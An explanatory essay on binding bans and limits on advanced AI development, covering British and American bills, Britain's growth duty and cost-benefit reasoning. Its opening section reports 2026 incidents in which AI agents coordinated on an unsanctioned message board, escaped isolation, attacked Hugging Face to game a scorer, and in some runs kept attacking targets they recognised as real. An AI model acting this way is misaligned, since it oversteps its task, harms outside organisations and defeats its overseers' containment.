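# Can binding prohibitions on advanced AI development win regulatory support?

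## Bans, limits and the duty to promote innovation

A binding limit on AI is a legally enforceable restriction on building or releasing AI systems. It can range from a total ban on a class of systems to an official's power to stop a single model. In September 2026, lawmakers in two countries proposed total bans on superintelligence. Mondaq (2026) reported that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill (one brought by an ordinary member, not the government) to prohibit the "development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability across most domains, though each bill defines it differently and people dispute the definition. Development covers training and modifying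 a model, and deployment covers using it or releasing it to others.

### What put bans on the agenda in 2026

The bills followed a summer in which AI models broke into the computers of real organisations. The largest case began on 8 July, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep isolated from one another exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share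 AI models.

Many of these agents had mistakenly been given tasks with no solution, and they began looking for ways to trick the automated scorer. METR judged that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Some agents joined even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. The counts are based on more than 70,000 messages and files, but the investigators warned that they are estimates because much of the analysis was delegated to AI agents that are often unreliable.

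After OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, its competitor Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In three incidents, its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had escaped a closed environment through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's models had internet access because of a configuration error. Anthropic had told them they had no access, and they mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. The company was assessing itself, however, and one of its findings fits that assessment badly. In all four runs of one incident, the model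 eventually concluded in its reasoning that the target was real but continued the attack.

On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, also through a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google had known of three similar intrusions since July. It made them public only in September, when the Wall Street Journal asked about them, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog (Willison, 2026). Google's explanation was that its model had done no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the target was real.

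MeriTalk (2026) reported that Sanders's office cited the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents together as the reason for a ban. The OpenAI incident supports a ban most strongly, because careful configuration would have prevented the other two but might not have contained the OpenAI agents.

Then the heads of the companies asked for a slower pace. On 9 September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning that the leading companies were racing towards AI they might be unable to control. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do.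 Within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay's direction, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had also signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the work, according to *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (NDTV, 2026).

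None of this amounted to support for a ban. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, then common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, then whatever agreement with authoritarian governments proved possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he also asked for legislation to set speed limits on recursive self-improvement. News reports blurred the difference between pacing and pausing. Reuters reported in *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, backed a "pause", but the words it quoted from her speech were "slow down" and "pace the frontier".

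Critics doubted even the milder request. Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that a refusal would expose "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to suit the firms they govern. A voluntary accord with the White House followed in September.

### Five kinds of binding rule

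Between the ban that Sanders wants and the evaluators that Amodei wants lie several other rules. Two bills in the US Congress supply an example of each kind, here from the strictest to the mildest:

1. A ban on a class of system. Sanders and Casar would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence.
2. A pause above a compute threshold, which is a legal trigger set by the number of computing operations used in training. The same bill would stop work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and has set clear rules, as described by Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.
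3. Approval before training or release. After the pause, any company that builds or sells such systems would need a charter from the department.
4. A halt power over a particular model. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict one model after a written finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).
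5. A duty to disclose. The FRONTIER Act would also require developers of the most powerful models to make disclosures and undergo audits, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*.

A duty to disclose is binding but does not limit development, since a company that reports everything may keep building. It could still cover conduct such as Google's two months of silence about its model's intrusions.

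The list is ordered by how much each rule forbids, not by how soon it would affect developers. A ban on superintelligence forbids a system that developers may not yet have built, while a pause at 10^25 operations would immediately stop work already under way. A pause differs from a ban in having a condition for ending, so the wording of that condition matters a great deal. For example, a pause that ends when a department has its staff will last as long as Congress fails to fund the posts.

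Compute thresholds are popular with drafters because a developer can count operations before anyone knows what a model can do. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar pause, and includes later fine-tuning and modification in the count (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026). But a better training technique can yield a more capable model from the same number of operations. A ban based on capability avoids that problem, but somebody has to judge, before a system exists, whether it would exceed human ability, or else let the developer build it and find out. A bill may therefore also restrict precursors, the capabilities and inputs that could lead to superintelligence, as Sobel's does.

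### Who enacts a limit and who applies it

Only a legislature, such as Parliament or Congress, can pass a statute that makes building superintelligence a crime. A regulator applies statutes and has only the powers they give it, so its staff cannot ban a technology just because they believe it is dangerous.

Much of the text in these bills therefore names an official and gives that official a power. The FRONTIER Act would give the halt power to the Secretary of Commerce. Without such a provision, a secretary who thought a model dangerous would have to persuade its developer to stop or find an existing power that applied. A 2025 Senate bill would instead have the Department of Energy review models above 10^26 operations, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers who did not comply, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Sanders and Casar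 would create a new department for this work.

Whether a ban can win "regulatory support" is two questions. The first is whether a legislature will enact it, which depends on votes, party control and timing. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the Sanders–Casar bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. The second is whether regulators will favour a limit and apply it, given their powers and instructions. The answers can differ, since a regulator may want a limit it has no power to impose, or a legislature may enact a power to halt development that officials never use.

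### Three forms of innovation mandate

Regulators increasingly work under an innovation mandate, a direction to promote growth, innovation or competitiveness. How much the mandate can affect a proposed limit depends on the mandate's legal form.

Some mandates are statutory duties. Britain's growth duty, for example, requires regulators to have regard to economic growth. A duty like this lasts until Parliament changes it, and a regulator that ignored it would risk a court challenge. It binds only regulators, so Parliament could still pass a ban.

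Executive policy is easier to make and to undo. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, within the limits of existing statutes, and a successor can revoke the order. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The process is voluntary, which fits the administration's preference for light regulation.

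A political priority has no legal force, so an agency would not break the law by acting against one. On 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. "It" was superintelligence, but Trump had just told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the remark is better read as being about AI in general than as a considered reply to the bill. Still, Trump can veto bills, and he appoints the Secretary of Commerce, who would hold the FRONTIER Act's halt power.

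A duty to promote innovation has the most effect where officials have discretion. A ban on building a certain system leaves them little to decide except whom to investigate first. A charter system or a power to order a halt requires a judgement about each case, and officials will make it with the duty in mind. These milder rules may therefore be easier to enact but more likely to go unused.

### Precaution and cost-benefit analysis

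Officials who have discretion need some way to weigh a possible disaster against a certain cost. Cost-benefit analysis is the usual one in economic regulation. Suppose that a rule costs $1 billion in lost output and lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, say from 3 per cent to 2 per cent. The expected benefit is the reduction in probability multiplied by the damage the disaster would do, and the rule pays if that product exceeds its cost:

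Δp × D > C, and so D > C ÷ Δp = $1 billion ÷ 0.01 = $100 billion

Here C is the cost of the rule, Δp is the reduction in the probability of the disaster, and D is the damage the disaster would cause. The rule is worth having only if that damage would exceed $100 billion.

In his September essay, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet and do "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". If D is $300 billion, lowering the chance of disaster by one percentage point is worth $3 billion, three times the rule's $1 billion cost. If the rule lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, the benefit is $300 million, which is less than the cost. The FRONTIER Act sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. For a disaster that just passed the property threshold,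 the rule would break even only if it cut the probability from 100% to zero.

The calculation depends on Δp, the gap between the probability of catastrophe with the rule and without it, and nobody can measure that gap. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's six bad runs out of 141,006, about one in 23,500, give a rate for small intrusions in one company's tests, and no accepted method turns that into the probability of a disaster. That leaves personal judgement. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* recalled that Amodei once put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. In November he rejected the picture of AI as dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the odds depend on what developers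 and governments do. He has a point, but it makes Δp harder to estimate, because both probabilities are unknown. Even the sign of Δp is in dispute, since Sacks and others hold that slowing down at home would let less careful countries catch up.

The precautionary principle holds that serious possible harm can justify restriction before anyone has proved the harm or put a number on the risk. In effect, it shifts the burden of proof from regulators to developers, who must show that their systems are safe. The case for it is strongest when the harm would be irreversible, because proof would come too late. Sanders made this kind of argument when he said that with a cliff ahead "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes."

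Critics reply that restriction can do serious harm too. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If the principle applies to delay as well as to the technology, it seems to forbid both building AI and banning it. Its defenders can answer that humanity can recover from a late cure but not from extinction. That answer is strong if extinction is a real possibility. But the principle needs some test of what counts as real, or any imaginable disaster would justify a ban, and such a test is a rough estimate of probability. Cost-benefit analysis has a similar problem. If D is human extinction, almost any reduction in risk, however tiny, will justify almost any sacrifice.

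Economists can use investment and sales to estimate roughly how much output would be lost under a limit on AI development, but nobody can price the harm it would prevent. An official with a legal duty to consider growth therefore has a figure for the cost and only opinions about the harm, unless the statute also specifies how to treat harms that can't be priced.

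## Britain's growth duty: what a regulator told to promote growth can prohibit

Britain's growth duty, in section 108 of the *Deregulation Act 2015*, requires regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". It has applied since 29 March 2017 and covers only the regulatory functions that ministers list. Regulatory functions are tasks such as licensing, inspecting, setting standards or enforcing rules. Regulators must, in particular, consider how much it matters for growth that they act only when needed and that any action is proportionate.

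### What "have regard" requires

A regulator that must have regard to growth has to consider growth before it decides, and should be able to show that it did, but it need not choose the option that produces the most growth. Courts have read similar wording this way. In *Baker*, a 2008 Court of Appeal case about public bodies' duty to have "due regard" to racial equality, Lord Justice Dyson held that officials had to consider the goal but did not have to achieve it.

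Section 108 requires a regulator to consider how proportionate action helps growth, but does not require the action itself to be proportionate. A regulator that honestly considered this and still imposed a disproportionate ban would not have breached the section, though it might lose in court on other grounds.

In April 2024 a minister told Parliament that the growth duty "does not and will not legitimise non-compliance with other duties or ..." (Hansard, 2024). Where growth conflicts with consumer or environmental protection, the Department for Business and Trade's *Growth duty* guidance leaves regulators to decide how to balance them. A regulator under the duty may therefore still prohibit anything its other powers allow it to.

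### Which regulators the duty covers

The duty applies to functions rather than organisations, so nobody can write a definitive list of the regulators it covers. In March, McDougall (2026), a business minister, sent a House of Lords committee the department's working list of about 60 entries, including the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Information Commissioner's Office. The duty doesn't apply to local councils or fire authorities. It does cover the embryo research regulator, but an Act of Parliament sets that regulator's best-known prohibition, and growth has no bearing on it.

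Ministers extended the duty on 21 May 2024 to Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat, which regulate communications, energy and water. Wildlife & Countryside Link, a coalition of environmental groups, objected to the inclusion of Ofwat during a period of public concern about the water industry. The government has since announced that it will abolish Ofwat and merge its work into a single water regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The extension excluded Ofcom's online safety work, according to the law firm Bates Wells. That work is the part of Ofcom's remit closest to consumer AI, since it concerns what people encounter online.

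The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's regulator of financial firms and markets, is missing from the list because it has its own growth objective. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 requires it to advance the British economy's competitiveness and its growth over the medium to long term, so far as it reasonably can. "Advance" is a stronger verb than "have regard to", but the objective is secondary. The FCA must pursue it while protecting consumers, keeping markets honest and promoting competition, and cannot sacrifice those main duties for it.

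The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, has two such duties. Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech* explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added growth and innovation to the regulator's remit, on top of the duty in section 108. Malcolm Dowden, a technology lawyer at the firm, recalled that peers had tabled amendments because they feared the change would weaken the protection of individuals.

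### The Regulating for Growth Bill

The government wants to strengthen the growth duty. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which sets out its legislative plans, announced a Regulating for Growth Bill. The Prime Minister's Office described three main changes in the accompanying briefing, *The King's Speech 2026* (2026).

The bill would first give a list of leading regulators a clear mandate "to prioritise growth", along with new reporting requirements. The UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) describes this as a duty to actively support growth. The legal difference could be large. A regulator can satisfy section 108 by considering growth and then deciding against it, whereas one with a duty to support growth would have to show what it had done.

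Ministers would also gain a statutory power to issue strategic steers defining what growth means for a particular regulator. These would replace guidance that is the same for every regulator.

The third change is a power to create regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which a business tests a product on the live market while the government relaxes some of the rules. The FCA has run a sandbox for about a decade. The new power would apply across the economy and could suspend legislation that blocks an innovation, according to the UK government's *Regulatory Sandboxes* pamphlet. The government would legislate for each sandbox, approve the businesses that take part, and set a time limit, and it could stop a test if risks emerged. If the evidence was good, the government could make the change permanent. One planned use is an AI Growth Lab, in which several regulators would jointly test AI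 products that span their fields.

If Parliament prohibited a kind of AI, a minister with a broad sandbox power might be able to relax the prohibition for a trial, a possibility the pamphlet does not discuss. That would depend on which Acts the power covers, and a careful drafter would exclude the ban from the power. Britain has almost no rules restricting AI development at present, so the power has little to relax.

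The government does not appear to have introduced the bill or published its text by early December 2026. On 7 September, after Andy Burnham had become prime minister, the chancellor, John Healey, promised that the sandbox powers would be ready to use in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). But Burnham's team seems to have shelved the Competition Reform Bill, a companion measure from the same King's Speech, according to Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026).

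### Does core protection stay first?

The Prime Minister's Office says that the legislation "is not about deregulation" and that regulators will continue to prioritise their core duties, such as safety or the environment. In the same briefing, it calls for a mandate to prioritise growth. A regulator cannot put both first when they conflict. Until the bill has a text, the claim that protections will keep their priority is a statement of intent, although the government has repeated it since 2024.

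Some critics doubt that the growth duty changes decisions. Carr (2026), in *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, noted that it is added to every other duty a regulator has. Officials who tried to count the duties on Natural England, the conservation regulator, gave up at 400. Former chief executives of Ofwat and Ofgem told Carr that they had so many duties they could do more or less whatever they wanted, since one of them would always justify it. On this view, a stronger instruction to promote growth will not make regulators bolder, because the more duties they must balance, the less any one duty affects their decisions. Carr spent three years on a rival proposal for a Regulators Bill and admits to an interest, but the argument does not depend on it.

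The official evidence is inconclusive. In *Regulating for growth* (2026), the National Audit Office could not determine whether the government's efforts had materially affected growth, because departments did not have the data. The business department had never monitored how regulators carried out the duty, according to the office's press release, *DBT and HMT must improve support for regulators to kickstart economic growth*. In 2016, Parliament passed a requirement for regulators to report on the duty, but ministers never brought it into force. Nearly three-quarters of the regulators the office surveyed said they were taking specific steps to implement the duty. This is some evidence that the duty has an effect, but the regulators were describing their own compliance.

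The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, in its May 2026 report *Time is money*, found a different weakness, which is that regulators do not know how much risk the government wants them to accept. The committee asked ministers for clear guidance on trade-offs and for "political cover" when a regulator takes a risk that turns out badly. Without that cover, officials have a personal reason to be cautious, because the public will blame the regulator for an accident but seldom notice a product that never reached the market. The growth duty works against that bias, and steers might do so more strongly.

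### A regulator considers refusing an AI system

These duties would matter if, for example, a company wanted to sell an AI system that reads hospital scans and reports cancers without a radiologist, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) was considering keeping it off the market. The MHRA oversees medical devices and is on McDougall's list.

The agency has to begin with its core duty and the powers that go with it. It can restrict a device to protect patients, and if trials show that the system misses more tumours than radiologists do, it has a good reason to use that power. If its staff instead worried that the company's next general-purpose model could escape human control, they could do nothing about it, because a model in training is not a medical device. The agency would lack the power to ban that model's development even if it had no growth duty.

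Next the agency must consider growth. The company will point to the figures in the King's Speech briefing. Nearly 750,000 imaging cases went more than four weeks without a report over the past year. Demand for scans is rising by about 7 per cent a year, while the government expects the number of radiologists to grow by about 3.9 per cent. If both rates hold for five years, the number of scans per radiologist will grow by a factor of

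1.07⁵ ÷ 1.039⁵ ≈ 1.40 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 1.16

or 16 per cent. Delay costs lives too, since each four-week wait for cancer treatment raises the risk of death by around ten per cent, according to the same briefing. The agency has to take this seriously, but may still conclude that missed tumours matter more.

Proportionality is the most likely reason for a refusal to become something milder, because the agency must consider whether action is needed and how much. It could approve the system on condition that a radiologist checks every negative result, or only for the types of scan on which it performs well. To justify a complete refusal, it would want evidence that such conditions would not protect patients. Trials can supply that evidence for a system that reads scans. If a model's danger is a catastrophe that has never happened, trials could not supply it, and an official told to act only when needed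 would struggle to show that action was needed.

If the bill passes, a minister might issue a steer that defines growth in health care as the rapid adoption of AI. This would make less difference to the MHRA, an executive agency of the health department that ministers can already influence, than to a regulator at arm's length, such as the Information Commissioner. The legal force of a steer is unknown. If regulators need only have regard to it, they could depart from it and give reasons. A steer could not lawfully require approval of an unsafe device if the bill protects core duties as the government promises. Still, regulators may read a steer as a warning. Dowden pointed out that a 2025 AI action plan had raised the possibility of moving functions away from regulators that proved too averse to risk.

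Finally, the company could ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The judge would decide whether the agency had the power to refuse, considered what the law required, followed a fair procedure and reached a conclusion open to a reasonable regulator, but not whether the system was safe. If the agency's papers did not show that it had considered growth, the court could quash the refusal and send the decision back. The agency could then consider growth properly and refuse again. A stronger duty would give the company's lawyers more to argue about, and the prospect of a lawsuit might persuade an agency with a small budget to approve the system.

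### The ban on crypto notes

The FCA's treatment of crypto exchange-traded notes is a test case for how a British regulator's ban fares. These notes are debt securities that trade on an exchange and follow the price of a cryptoasset such as bitcoin. From 6 January 2021 the FCA banned firms from selling them, and crypto derivatives such as futures, to retail customers. It argued that ordinary investors could not value the products reliably and had no legitimate need for them, that the underlying markets suffered from abuse and financial crime, and that prices were highly volatile. It estimated that the ban would save retail investors around £53 million. The FCA imposed the ban even though most respondents to its consultation opposed it.

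The FCA had no growth objective then. The objective took effect in August 2023, and the FCA began to retreat in March 2024, when it allowed exchanges to list the notes for professional investors. In June 2025 it proposed opening them to the public, and David Geale, its executive director for payments and digital finance, presented the proposal as support for the growth and competitiveness of the British crypto industry. The FCA lifted the ban on 8 October 2025, after four years and nine months. It required firms to follow its rules on financial promotions and the notes to trade on a recognised British exchange.

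The timing suggests that the growth objective contributed to the FCA's decision, and the FCA itself cited growth. But it also argued that the market had developed and that people understood the products better. Foreign regulators had moved in the same direction, and American investors had been able to buy funds holding bitcoin since January 2024. The FCA also kept its ban on crypto derivatives for retail customers, although the same objective applied. The objective probably made the FCA more willing to reconsider a prohibition for which the evidence had weakened, but did not force it to abandon one it still thought necessary.

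An AI ban could follow a similar path if a regulator made it under its own rules. The FCA could impose and lift its ban without a vote in Parliament, so the ban lasted only as long as the FCA thought the risk justified it. That flexibility is reasonable for a product whose buyers mostly lose their own money, but less so for a technology whose harm might be irreversible, since a regulator that lifted a ban too early could not correct the mistake.

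### Who could prohibit AI development now

No British regulator has power over AI development as such. The government's policy is to regulate AI where people use it, through each sector's regulator. Existing rules already cover an AI system in a hospital or a bank, but they generally don't cover a frontier model that is still in training and not yet in use.

Data protection law comes closest to an exception. The Information Commissioner can order an organisation to stop using personal data unlawfully, which can include using it to train a model. In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train its models on British users' public posts after the regulator asked it to. Meta went ahead that September with changes that made it easier for users to object. The regulator was concerned with how Meta used people's data, and it could not have intervened on the ground that the resulting model was too capable.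 A developer could therefore train a dangerous model on lawfully obtained data without giving the Information Commissioner a reason to intervene.

The AI Security Institute, a government body, studies dangerous capabilities and tests models from the leading companies with their agreement. In a House of Lords debate on 16 July 2026, a peer said the institute had no power to compel companies to engage with it, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister did not dispute this, and said the government would legislate where it saw a need but preferred "context-specific regulation". If the institute found that a model was dangerous, it could advise ministers and warn the company, but it could not order the company to stop training. Companies could also decline testing.

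Ministers could not close this gap with a strategic steer, because a steer guides how a regulator uses its existing powers. A power to stop AI development as such would require new legislation, the route Sobel's bill takes.

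## Britain's bill to prohibit superintelligence

Alex Sobel, a backbench MP in the governing Labour Party, introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, drafted it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The text ControlAI published, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence in the United Kingdom. The definition that lawyers quoted in September differs from that text by a word, so the wording may have changed slightly since publication.

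### A definition by outcome

The draft defines superintelligence as a system that can cause serious damage to national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not depend on how intelligent the system is or how much compute was used to train it.

The bill defines the systems it would prohibit by what they could do to the state, so capable but harmless systems stay legal. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already outperforms people at that task, so a ban on superhuman ability would need an exception for it. The bill's definition excludes AlphaFold because it cannot subvert the police. The definition also will not go out of date as training techniques improve, as a compute threshold would.

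The word "can" makes the offence hard to prove. Nobody can show that a system could overpower a government before the system exists, and afterwards the only conclusive proof would be the system doing it. Evaluators can test parts of the ability, such as hacking in a closed environment, but they would have to infer from those tests whether the system had the whole ability. A jury would have to be sure of that inference before it convicted anyone.

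The definition may also cover too much, because it does not require the system to act on its own. A program that helped criminals to disable police databases might meet it without being anything like a superintelligence. Courts would probably read the definition in the light of the Act's purpose, but a developer facing a life sentence would want tighter wording. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate proposal for a power to shut down data centres, uses a narrower definition that covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

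### What prosecutors would have to prove

The draft bill avoids the problem of proof by also criminalising steps towards superintelligence. A person would commit an offence by intentionally doing work designed to develop such a system or to facilitate its development, or by recklessly disregarding the risk of doing so. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone succeeded, and would rely mainly on precursors.

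Ministers would have to designate four abilities as precursor skills: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. An ability counts only if an AI system can exercise it with little or no human direction. Under the draft, work designed to make a system materially better at one of these skills counts as facilitating superintelligence. An improvement is material if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase.

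If a British security firm trained a model to break into its clients' networks by itself, so that the clients could fix the flaws it found, the people in charge would, on a plain reading, commit an offence under the draft bill. The draft rules out the defence that they intended the work to produce benefits, or that it was secondary to research for another purpose.

A company that did not intend to improve these skills could still be guilty of recklessness. Models that get better at programming, for example, tend to get better at hacking too. If a precursor skill has materially improved, the draft presumes that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. Prosecutors would then have to show that the developer failed to consider the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have. The home secretary would prescribe precautions, such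 as filtering the training data, and skipping them would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

The draft also prohibits automated AI research, in which AI systems design or train other AI systems without a person approving each material stage in advance. This provision targets recursive self-improvement. A company could comply by having staff approve every stage, but the draft does not specify how well they must understand what they approve.

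These provisions would restrict work that companies are doing now. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who speaks for ControlAI, argued that slowing the race would do nothing about the threat, whereas a ban would leave other AI development free to continue. Miotti was describing a draft for the US Congress. Under the British draft, work on narrow systems like AlphaFold could continue, but it is doubtful that work on general-purpose models could, because one round of training can improve their programming, persuasion and planning at once.

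The penalties are severe. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could pay £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a further fine of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. For a company with a turnover of £100 billion, the main fine could reach £10 billion and the daily fine

£100 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ £13.7 million

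The court would also have to order the forfeiture of the model and, unless investigators needed it as evidence, its destruction.

### Powers, proportionality and the limits of British law

The home secretary, who is responsible for policing and security, would hold the enforcement powers. These include issuing an emergency direction to stop work for up to six months, with renewals, if the home secretary reasonably believed that a precursor skill was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. This would apply even if the developer had broken no law. Designated suppliers of computing power would have to keep registers of their customers, but the draft sets no limit on how much computing power anyone may use.

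The draft contains nothing like the growth duty, but it does require the precautions to be proportionate to the risk. Before making them, the home secretary must lay a statement before Parliament describing the threats they address and giving the "evidence or reasoning" for thinking they are adequate and go no further than necessary. The words "or reasoning" would let the home secretary rely on a well-argued account of how the harm could occur, where an ordinary regulator would want evidence.

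The ban would apply only where a substantial part of the work took place in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent company could move a project and its management abroad. The draft therefore requires the home secretary to seek an international agreement banning superintelligence, hold ministerial meetings on the subject at least twice a year and report to Parliament annually. It does not require the home secretary to secure an agreement, since a British statute cannot make the United States or China sign a treaty.

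### How far the bill got

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. He likened a superintelligence to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Unless MPs successfully oppose it, the bill receives a formal first reading and its sponsor names a day for the second reading, when the Commons debates the principle. The rule gives a bill publicity but does not guarantee time for that debate.

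The Commons sets aside a limited number of Fridays for backbench bills. According to Parallel Parliament, bills whose sponsors did well in a ballot go first, and the rest are unlikely to progress unless nobody objects. When debating time runs out, the clerk reads the titles of the remaining bills, and a single shout of "Object" puts a bill off to another day. In a July 2025 transcript on Westminster Brief, MPs object to a series of bills this way, including one on climate and one on proportional representation. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted that MPs often propose backbench bills to raise awareness of an issue.

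Sobel's bill was due its second reading on 13 November, with four other bills listed ahead of it, according to UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026). ABC Money's *Second-home planning bill stalls at second reading* (2026) reports that the first of these, which would restrict second homes, stalled, and that its Liberal Democrat sponsor said ministers had blocked it. The Commons does not appear to have debated Sobel's bill. No outlet seems to have reported a vote on it, and a vote in favour of banning superintelligence would have made international news.

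The bill's main weakness was that the government opposed it. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers (members of the House of Lords) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to seek an international agreement through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

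The letter had supporters across the parties, but they were few, since the Commons alone has 650 members. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel writes that more than 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. This demand is milder than a ban and seems to attract more support. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also asked for a comprehensive AI bill with a new statutory system of oversight, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026).

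### The Lords debate of January 2026

Peers had debated the case for a moratorium on 29 January, more than seven months before Sobel introduced his bill. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who had ControlAI's support, asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligence. He argued that companies would not slow down on their own because each feared its competitors, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). He thought governments had reason to agree, since neither the United States nor China would gain by losing control of its own military systems. He pointed out that states had made nuclear and chemical weapons treaties in similarly turbulent times, and that Britain had limited embryo research before scientists could reach the limit.

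Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, replied that a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because President Trump would not regulate AI or help others to do so. She wanted Britain to act alone in the meantime by requiring companies to report what they were doing and submit to audit. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, cited the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as proof that agreement can come fast. He wrongly said that every country had signed it within two years, when universal ratification took until 2009.

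Events have supported Neville-Jones's objection. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes Trump as writing in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Her objection applies more to Sobel's proposed duty to seek a treaty than to his domestic ban, which doesn't need American consent.

Lord Tarassenko, who belongs to no party, thought that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on whether to compel companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute, which now tests them only by agreement. The Conservative Lord Markham shared his doubt about enforcement. He noted that North Korea acquired nuclear weapons even though they need enrichment plants that other countries can observe, and said that AI would be far easier to hide. Lord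 Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, accepted that enforcement would be even harder than agreement but said that there was no choice. His answer is weak because the need for a rule does not make it enforceable. A better answer is that companies train frontier models in very large data centres, which inspectors can find. Sobel's customer registers and inspections rely on this and would stop working if a small amount of compute became enough to train such models.

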